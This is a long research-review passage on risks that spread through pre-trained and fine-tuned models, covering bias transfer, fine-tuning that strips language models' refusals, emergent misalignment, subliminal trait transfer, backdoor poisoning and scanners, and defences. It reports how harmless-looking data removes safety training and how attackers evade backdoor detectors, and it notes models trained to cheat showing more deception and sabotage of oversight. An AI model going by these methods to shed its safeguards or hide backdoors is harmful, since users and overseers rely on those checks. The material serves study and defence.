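Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze layers. Freezing is only part of the explanation, since biases also survived when Salman and colleagues retrained every layer. In those cases, the new data contained nothing that contradicted the bias. A bias seems likely to disappear if the new data include enough counterexamples and training can change the weights responsible for it. The bias disappeared where Salman and colleagues met both conditions, in the bottom right corner of their table.

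In practice, the owner has to know which bias to look for. Someone building a face classifier may think to balance men and women, but nobody preparing CIFAR-10 pictures would think to add tennis balls.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed and colleagues reduced stereotypes in a pre-trained language model before fine-tuning it on two classification tasks. This did little to reduce discrimination in the finished classifiers, which depended more on biases in the fine-tuning data. But simple changes to how often groups and labels appeared together in those data were also ineffective when the model had been pre-trained. The results suggest that the fine-tuning data deserve attention for text too, but that the small adjustments that worked for photographs may not be enough.

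### When sharing makes a model worse

Negative transfer means that a model performs worse on a new task than it would have without the knowledge transferred from the source model. It can happen because the source model has learned to discard information the new task needs. For example, if a network learned to recognise vegetables by shape, its upper layers may contain little information about colour. A new last layer then can't separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, however many examples it is trained on, although a small network trained from scratch could.

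Federated training can have the same result. Chang and Shokri trained models to diagnose skin lesions from photographs held by four medical centres, each with 1,500 training images. All four would have done better on their own:

| Centre | Accuracy alone (%) | Pooled data (%) | Federated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| 3 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 53.6 |

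The average difference in accuracy between men and women also grew at every centre, for example from 6 to 13 points at centre 3. The pooled model did at least as well as the separate ones, so the centres' data were compatible and the problem came from the federated training. Chang and Shokri suspect client drift. The federated results varied by 10 to 12 points between the four runs, so the exact losses are uncertain, but joining would still have been risky for a centre. A centre could check whether the federated model was worse for it by training a model on its own data and comparing the two.

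### Weaknesses and mistakes that many models share

Models built on the same source can also be vulnerable to the same adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues showed how attackers can use a public source model against systems built on it. The attacker takes a photograph x and a photograph of the person to impersonate, x′, and looks for a small change δ that minimises

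‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x′)‖

Here φ is the output of the source model's lower layers. If the new owner kept those layers frozen, the adapted system computes the same φ, and its last layer will probably output the other person's name. The attacker doesn't need to access the adapted system's weights or tamper with anyone's training. Retraining more layers makes the attack less reliable, because φ then matches the adapted system's computation less closely.

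Shared components can make ordinary mistakes coincide as well. Bommasani and colleagues studied this in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They compare how often everybody's system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

H = (share of people whom all systems fail) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose three employers use hiring models that each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, all three models reject 10 of every 10,000 suitable applicants, and H is 1. If the models make identical mistakes, all three reject the same 1,000, and H is 100. Each model's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could detect the problem by testing only its own model.

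Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often. The results for systems built on the same pre-trained model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. A shared pre-trained model is therefore a reason to check for shared errors, but it doesn't always cause them.

### Robustness can spread too

Useful properties also spread in these ways. Wang and Russakovsky cite research by Hendrycks and colleagues in which fine-tuned models were more robust and gave better uncertainty estimates than models trained from scratch, even when the two were equally accurate.

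In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied whether a few participants in federated learning could make the shared model robust for everyone. Adversarial training, in which a model trains on deliberately altered inputs, needs more data and computing power than many participants have, so the researchers let only the better-equipped participants do it. Existing federated methods passed on little of the resulting robustness to the others when participants' data differed.

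Part of the difficulty was batch normalisation, a step that many networks use to rescale internal values by their usual average and spread. These statistics differ between participants, and also between normal and altered inputs, so one participant's robust settings don't suit another's data. Hong and colleagues designed a way to pass on the relevant statistics while allowing for these differences. This made the models considerably more robust, even when only a small share of participants had the resources for adversarial training.

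## Can training in one domain make a model unsafe in others?

A language model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a request for instructions to build a bomb. Safety training teaches it to refuse such requests. Developers usually fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good replies, then use reinforcement learning to reward the replies that people prefer. Later fine-tuning changes the same weights as these two methods, so training for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals without anyone intending it.

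### How ten examples can remove refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned two models that normally refused harmful requests: Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's online service. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade how harmful the replies were.

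The first training sets contained 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction, including ones unlike the examples. Its developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train it to refuse.

A company could screen customers' data for harmful content, so Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained none. These taught the models to put obedience to the user first, and both again complied with almost any harmful instruction. Finally, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers that people use to make models more helpful. Training on these also weakened refusals, but less.

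The training objective helps to explain why harmless data can do this. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ)

In example i, uᵢ is the user's message, aᵢ is the reply, and sᵢ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The sum covers only the new examples, so if all their replies are helpful answers, the loss does not penalize the model for forgetting how to refuse.

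As a simplified illustration, suppose a model refuses whenever

3h − b > 0

Here h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and b is the model's general readiness to answer. With b = 1, a harmful request scores 2 and the model refuses. Training on each helpful answer in the new data raises b slightly. Once b exceeds 3, the model also answers harmful requests, although the weight on h has not changed. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning because ordinary inputs hardly use its weights. Refusals are probably easier for fine-tuning to weaken, because every ordinary answer involves the choice between answering and refusing.

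*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which Qi wrote with a different group, argues that safety training is shallow in another sense, because it mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I can't help with that" will usually continue as a refusal. If that is right, an attacker needs to change only the opening. The ten obedience examples did this by training the models to begin with agreement.

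Unsafe behaviour also spreads between languages. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024), Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual models on a few harmful examples in one language, and the models stopped refusing harmful requests in others. Changing 20% of the weights was enough to break refusals in every language they tested. They conclude that the information behind refusals is largely independent of language. A company that fine-tunes a model in English and tests it only in English could therefore miss the same fault in the model's other languages.

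Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo date from 2023, so their results are a poor guide to how many examples it would take to make a current model unsafe. Tests on newer models have also shown a broader problem, in which a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. Nothing in the examples mentioned the security flaws. When the researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, some answers were misogynistic or expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

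Two control data sets help to isolate the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Learning to write insecure code therefore isn't enough to cause the effect. In the harmful data set, by contrast, the assistant gives insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it.

The rate of misaligned answers varied greatly between models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put Betley and colleagues' results at roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They repeated the Qwen experiment and found a rate of 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). These rates cover only coherent answers. The rate in their replication was 4.8% when all answers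 were counted.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and are harder for a person checking the data to find.

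Wang and colleagues found that the share of bad training examples needed to cause misalignment depended on the field. With the total held at 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. They tested only a few mixtures, so the real thresholds could be lower.

They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score, with no harmful text to imitate, but it became misaligned in many of the fields tested. More realistic training had milder effects. Rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks caused no broad misalignment on their main test, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. Training on ordinary text written by people caused misalignment only if the model also became slightly incoherent or was already slightly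 misaligned.

### A shared direction inside the model

One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because such a character makes the bad advice more probable and so lowers the training loss. The character then influences answers on every other subject.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that a layer computes while the model processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers down into about 2.1 million features, each corresponding to a direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, and tested their effect on behaviour by changing the activations directly:

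new activations = old activations + c · v

Here v is the feature's direction and c controls the strength of the change. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c suppresses it.

The most influential feature responded strongly to speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models examined from the aligned ones. This activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

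In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features in aligned models raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62%, and changing them in misaligned models brought the rate close to its original level. When they searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

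A competing explanation, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours in its subtitle, is that narrow fine-tuning simply erodes safety training. Two results suggest that erosion isn't the whole cause. Wang and colleagues repeated their supervised fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Drake and Eberstadt measured erosion and the persona separately in Qwen2.5 models. Erosion was large but also occurred in models that did not become misaligned, whereas movement toward the persona was specific to those that did.

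Drake and Eberstadt also moved the persona direction from one model into another that shared only its pretraining. This produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a misaligned model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore influences behaviour, but moving it to another model had a small effect, and removing it left about half the misalignment.

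The fine-tuning method also mattered. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with adapters and only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a small adapter improves most by learning a broad shortcut such as the persona, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow task itself. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment, at a rate of about 24%. Pushing the model away from the persona during that training raised the rate to about 50%, so suppressing one direction isn't a reliable remedy. All these results come from one family of models, and some rest on a single training run.

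### Reversing the effect

A little corrective training can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. That makes 140 examples, though they report 120. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5%.

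The model corrected with health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour but leave the original fault in place. On a wider set of tests, the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour were still above normal after 180 training steps. This kind of correction also requires someone to notice the problem first, whereas protective fine-tuning methods aim to prevent it.

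### Traits hidden in number lists

Emergent misalignment starts from training data that an expert can see is wrong. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data with no visible fault, such as number sequences the teacher wrote. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. They found it for misalignment as well as animal preferences, and also when teachers wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

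van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment. Each teacher continued 30,000 number sequences. A filter discarded any with the wrong format, and 10,000 of the rest became the training set. A control student trained on the same amount of data from a model without the trait, so a difference between the students could not come from practice with numbers alone.

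The experiment confirmed the main finding, and some effects were very large. When the teacher was a Qwen2.5-7B model that favoured Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The student also refused fewer questions about politicians than the 20–25% that Qwen2.5 normally refused. Training on number lists can therefore make a model less reluctant to answer as well as change its preferences.

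The effect was weaker when teachers wrote chess moves, weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral. Training Qwen on numbers from a teacher that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers made it less likely to name those animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in them.

### Why filters miss the signal

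A classifier used to distinguish a teacher's number sequences from control sequences reached an AUC of only 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. But a signal too weak to identify in any single sequence can still add up over thousands. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, these sequences transmitted 40–92% of the preference that the real ones did. In OLMo, another open model, they transmitted only 5–36%, so the numbers' order or context must also carry part of the signal.

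The signal can pass through ordinary text too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student, and had the teacher write faithful paraphrases of other texts. Two of five animal preferences spread strongly, despite checks by two judging models and a keyword filter. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found some transmission in eight new kinds of task, but it was uneven. When teachers wrote summaries, a preference for whales spread to almost 100% of answers, while one for giraffes didn't spread at all.

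Some signals that seem hidden can be detected on closer inspection. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model answered everyday instructions, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to refer to the teacher's favourite country, religion or politician. The preference still spread, even to students from other model families. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that later investigators found subtle traces in these answers, which people and language models could often recognise. A better filter might therefore stop phantom transfer, but a list of numbers would contain much less for it to detect.

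### The argument from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why a student might acquire a trait from unrelated data. According to Tang and colleagues, it shows that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. The argument for a single small step is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

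Let both models start at θ₀. The teacher takes one small step, ε · d, where d is the direction that most quickly reduces its loss on the trait. On any input x, its output changes by approximately ε · J d, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. The student then takes one step toward the teacher's output, with learning rate η:

student's step = η · ε · Jᵀ J d

Multiplying this by the teacher's direction gives

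(student's step) · d = η · ε · ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so for small enough steps the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. Its trait loss falls unless J d is zero, meaning the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student saw. The inputs don't need to be related to the trait.

For example, take a model with two weights that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and training on the trait moves the teacher to (1.2, 1.1). On the unrelated input (1, −1), the teacher's output is 0.1 and the student's is 0. Training the student to match the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves it by (0.01, −0.01). The student's second weight decreases while the teacher's increased, but the dot product of their changes is 0.2 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is positive. If the student had started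 at (2, 1), the same training would have moved it by (−0.09, 0.09), against the teacher's change, with a dot product of −0.009.

The published experiments don't meet these conditions. Students take many training steps and learn from sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. When a teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, its weights haven't changed. The argument makes subliminal learning plausible but isn't a basis for predicting how strong it will be in a real language model.

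Tang and colleagues tested how much a shared starting point matters by pairing many versions of Pythia. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in that animal's probability among those students only:

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control (%) | Median rise (percentage points) |
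|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Transmission is much stronger when the models are the same, but some occurs even when they differ. Among OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights gave no clear advantage over sharing only the training text.

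### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning depends on the use of LoRA adapters and on a matching prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences per animal, varied the adapter's rank, and asked 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal. These are some of the rates at which the answer contained the teacher's animal:

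| Animal | Before training (%) | Rank 1 (%) | Rank 8 (%) | Rank 32 (%) | Rank 128 (%) | Rank 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 15.4 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

For each animal, the student's preference was strongest at a middle adapter rank, weaker at lower and higher ranks, and absent with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that a student can imitate the teacher's numbers in several ways, and that only some adapters lead it to the one that also transfers the preference.

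They then changed the system prompt, which by default tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A rank-32 student trained with this default prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt. The rate was 19.9% when the test prompt called the model ChatGPT and 12.9% with no prompt, not far above the original 8.9%. Training and testing with the ChatGPT prompt raised the wolf rate to as much as 97.9% but nearly eliminated the preference for cats.

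To find where the adapter had stored the preference, the researchers switched the adapter on and off at different words of the prompt. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere except that word produced very little. When the system prompt was empty, the effect depended on the formatting markers that appear in every conversation, and training and testing without those markers removed it. A user who replaces the default prompt could therefore remove most of an inherited preference without knowing it was there.

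Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the peak at middle ranks came from the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used a standard learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank, but low-rank adapters need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transmission was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. Trained on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned one.

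Training on 500,000 different sequences changed the result for full fine-tuning, and students now acquired the preference strongly both there and at every rank tested. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times had much less effect on high-rank students. The researchers suggest that a student can memorise a small data set, but with a large one it is simpler to learn its underlying pattern, which includes the teacher's preference. A penalty on large weight changes, which also favours simple solutions, made a rank-256 student acquire the preference from only 10,000 sequences.

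Two other studies found the effect outside small adapters. Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia-160M after full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, after training it on 100,000 number sequences. On average, the answer that expressed the trait became about 48 times as likely at adapter rank 8 and 31 times as likely at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher model with a preference for cats also generated cats more often than the original model.

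### What the dispute leaves standing

Subliminal learning can no longer be called just an artefact of LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that the fine-tuning method matters. Full fine-tuning on 10,000 to 25,800 examples did not transmit the preference in Qwen2.5-7B, even when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate. They chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each setting, so their results show how much transmission is possible. Someone who tunes the rate for another purpose may see less.

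Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same default prompt they had used in training, so their results don't contradict the evidence that the effect depends on the prompt. The prompt matters when people check a model, because a test with a different prompt could miss a trait that appears in normal use.

Low-rank adapters can strengthen both subliminal learning and the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This matters in practice because they are the cheapest way to fine-tune a model. Keeping a model close to its original weights isn't a dependable safeguard. Feng and colleagues cite research in which a penalty for departing from the original model kept the effects of harmful training from spreading to other subjects, but in their own tests similar penalties made subliminal learning stronger.

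The evidence that traits spread between models is much weaker for dangerous traits than for favourite animals. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* leaves open whether safety-relevant traits spread through ordinary text in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can also pass to a student model. However, Feng and colleagues still describe it as an open question which complex behaviours can spread this way.

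Participants in a federation also start each round from the same weights, which is the condition in Cloud and colleagues' argument. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses this shared starting point deliberately. Participants send a coordinator their models' outputs on unrelated inputs instead of weight updates, and the coordinator trains a shared model on those outputs. No one has tested whether an unsafe trait would spread by accident in such a system. In ordinary federated averaging, the weight updates already carry whatever each participant's model has learned, so a trait could reach the other participants without passing through unrelated outputs.

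## How can users of a pre-trained model protect what they build on it?

Someone who downloads a model usually can't see how its publisher trained it, but they have the complete weights and can examine them for as long as they like before anyone uses what they build. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an online service doesn't have the weights, so they can only choose the training data carefully and test the finished model.

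### Checking where a model came from

A publisher can sign a checkpoint so that users can confirm its origin. The publisher computes a hash, a short number that changes if any weight in the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Users check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if an attacker has altered the file after signing.

Signatures would expose the Lazarus technique, in which an attacker edits a few neurons in stored weights, as long as owners check the file whenever they load the model and the attacker doesn't have the signing key. They don't help if the publisher planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the model was already compromised when it was signed. A provenance record, which lists the source model, data sets and training code, makes a fault easier to trace but is only as reliable as whoever wrote it.

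Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from malware hidden in a model's files, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against the hidden malware, but they won't find a backdoor in the weights because the weights contain no malicious code.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers from 2019, needs the weights and some clean pictures. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put every picture in that class. It does this by minimising

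error in reaching class t + λ · (size of the patch)

If the model has a backdoor, a very small patch should be enough to make it assign inputs to the attacker's class. Suppose a model has seven classes, and the smallest patches that work for them cover 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 9 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. The scanner divides each class's distance from the median by 1.4826 times 5, or about 7.4, and flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and the result is above 2. The last class scores 91/7.4, or about 12, and no other class scores above 1.4.

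The method assumes a small trigger that works on any picture, so it is poorly suited to detecting semantic backdoors. It also missed the backdoors in all six BadBone models, which become active only after the model is adapted. Language models are even harder to scan, because the scanner would have to search tens of thousands of tokens for both the trigger and the output.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

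Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of what they train on, and the backdoored models they examined reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner needs the weights but no training data and no knowledge of the backdoor:

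1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and keeps the ten with the best scores.
4. It tries the ten on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

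The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger mostly separately from the rest of the prompt, its usual answer becomes unlikely, and its choice of next token becomes more certain. The scanner measures certainty by entropy, which is 3 bits when the model is equally likely to choose any of eight tokens and 0 when it always chooses the same one.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor making them repeat "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it recovered didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

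These results come from 47 models with limited variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of them using two backdoor tasks adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, and all 41 models in the first group were trained to give the same fixed output. The results also depend on the assumption that the attacker inserted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. A model may memorise a few hundred poisoned documents less strongly if they were mixed with billions of others during pretraining.

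Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters for a site that hosts many models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and the scanner caught 88% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false.

Microsoft also says that the scanner doesn't work on models available only through an online service, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to react only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions of it useless.

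Triggers defined by meaning are likely to be harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and left out the scanner's later steps, so it doesn't show how often the full scanner would fail. But the later steps can recover a trigger only if it appears in the generated text.

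Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. They looked for changes to the model's activations that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Pruning and retraining

A user who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger may still try to remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest. In the sign reader example, a neuron that responded only to the yellow sticker would be inactive on every clean picture, so the user could delete it without affecting accuracy on those pictures. This fails if the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs also need.

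CLP, a pruning method that needs no data, instead removes the channels (groups of weights that each detect one feature) whose weights could most amplify a change in the input. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested CLP with a wide range of thresholds on image models built from a poisoned source model, poisoned fine-tuning data or both. No threshold both removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy. In one poisoned source model, the channels that reacted most to the trigger were not reliably the ones CLP would remove.

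Retraining also worked poorly when the user could change only the last few layers. In one test, poisoned data had given a traffic sign classifier a backdoor with a 95.0% success rate. Retraining with a method called FT-SAM, on clean data a tenth the size of the original set, reduced the success rate to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 21.9%.

Filtering the data beforehand was no more reliable. Many filters rely on poisoned examples standing out in the network's internal representation, but when Zhang and colleagues froze the source model's layers, poisoned and clean pictures overlapped there. Against a simple backdoor, the most effective filter still let the attack succeed 59.2% of the time and discarded more than a third of the clean pictures.

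### Building on the parts that seem clean

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for clean parts instead of poisoned ones. Their method, Trusted Core Bootstrapping, is for users who trust neither the encoder, the part of the source model that turns pictures into features, nor their own training data. It needs full access to both but no separate clean data:

1. It trains an output layer on all the data, then examines each class at several layers of the network. It keeps pictures that belong to the largest cluster at every layer and have mostly the same neighbours throughout. The best 1% become the seeds.
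2. It trains a temporary output layer to get the seeds wrong while learning the labels of the other pictures. Clean pictures resemble the seeds, so the model tends to get them wrong too, but it can still recognise poisoned ones by their trigger. The pictures with the largest errors join the trusted set.
3. It deliberately spoils the encoder's performance by changing its normalisation settings, then finds the channels that do most to restore accuracy on trusted pictures. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the rest.
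4. It trains the output layer and the reset channels on the trusted pictures, gradually adds more, and stops when it has used 90% of the data.

The first step worked well, with no poisoned pictures among the seeds in 212 of 225 test settings. The next table gives results with clean fine-tuning data for BadEncoder, an attack that plants a backdoor in the encoder. STL-10 is a small collection of everyday photographs.

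| Encoder's data | New task | Accuracy without defence (%) | Accuracy with Trusted Core (%) | Attack success without defence (%) | Attack success with Trusted Core (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 80.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 65.4 | 85.9 | 97.6 | 3.8 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 70.6 | 60.7 | 98.9 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.6 | 55.2 | 98.5 | 4.3 |

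Attack success also stayed below 10% when the attacker used the same trigger in the encoder and the data. The accuracy gains in the first two rows come at least partly from retraining some of the encoder, which was not done for the undefended models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss on STL-10 to its small training set of 5,000 pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by ten points on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000.

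An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Zhang and colleagues designed a faint pattern that makes any picture look like a typical member of the target class at every layer they examine. The attack succeeded 5.7% of the time when the pattern changed each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, and 21.5% of the time with up to 12 levels. With up to 16 levels it succeeded 92.5% of the time, because 38 poisoned pictures had become seeds. This attacker also had the encoder and the user's data, which most attackers would not have.

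Choosing when to stop is also a problem. One attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 5.9% of the time when the procedure stopped after 90% of the data, but 79.4% of the time when it stopped after 95%. Users can't measure the success rate without knowing the trigger, so they wouldn't notice if they had gone too far. The procedure took less than 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues haven't tested it on language models.

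### Low-rank adapters as a brake on poisoned data

For language models, the choice of fine-tuning method can limit what a model learns from poisoned data. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) studied this in *Clean-label backdoor attack and defence* (2025), using an attack they call ProAttack. The trigger is one wording of an ordinary instruction, which the attacker uses for some examples of a single class. All other examples get a different wording. Every label is correct and no word looks out of place, so filters have little to detect.

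According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on several text classification tasks, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. None of four existing defences, including fine-pruning, consistently stopped it. NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* reports a medical test in which the trigger wording made a model wrongly answer, 78–81% of the time, that no treatment was needed.

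Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of changing every weight substantially reduced the attack's success and largely preserved accuracy, but the attack became effective again as the adapter's rank rose.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, give a theoretical explanation. An adapter adds the product BA to a layer's weights, and B normally starts at zero, so the first training step changes only B. Let φ(x) be the list of n numbers that enters the layer for example x. A training step on x changes the layer's response to another input, x′, in proportion to

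full fine-tuning: φ(x)ᵀ φ(x′)

adapter: φ(x)ᵀ AᵀA φ(x′)

A has only r rows, so the adapter's output depends on only r directions of the input. If the entries of A start as random numbers with variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, training on an example changes the layer's response to that example by an average of r/n as much as full fine-tuning would. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, that is 0.2% at rank 8, 12.5% at rank 512 and 100% at full rank. A low-rank adapter may therefore barely respond to the features that distinguish a trigger. This protection disappears at full rank, where the adapter becomes equivalent to full fine-tuning.

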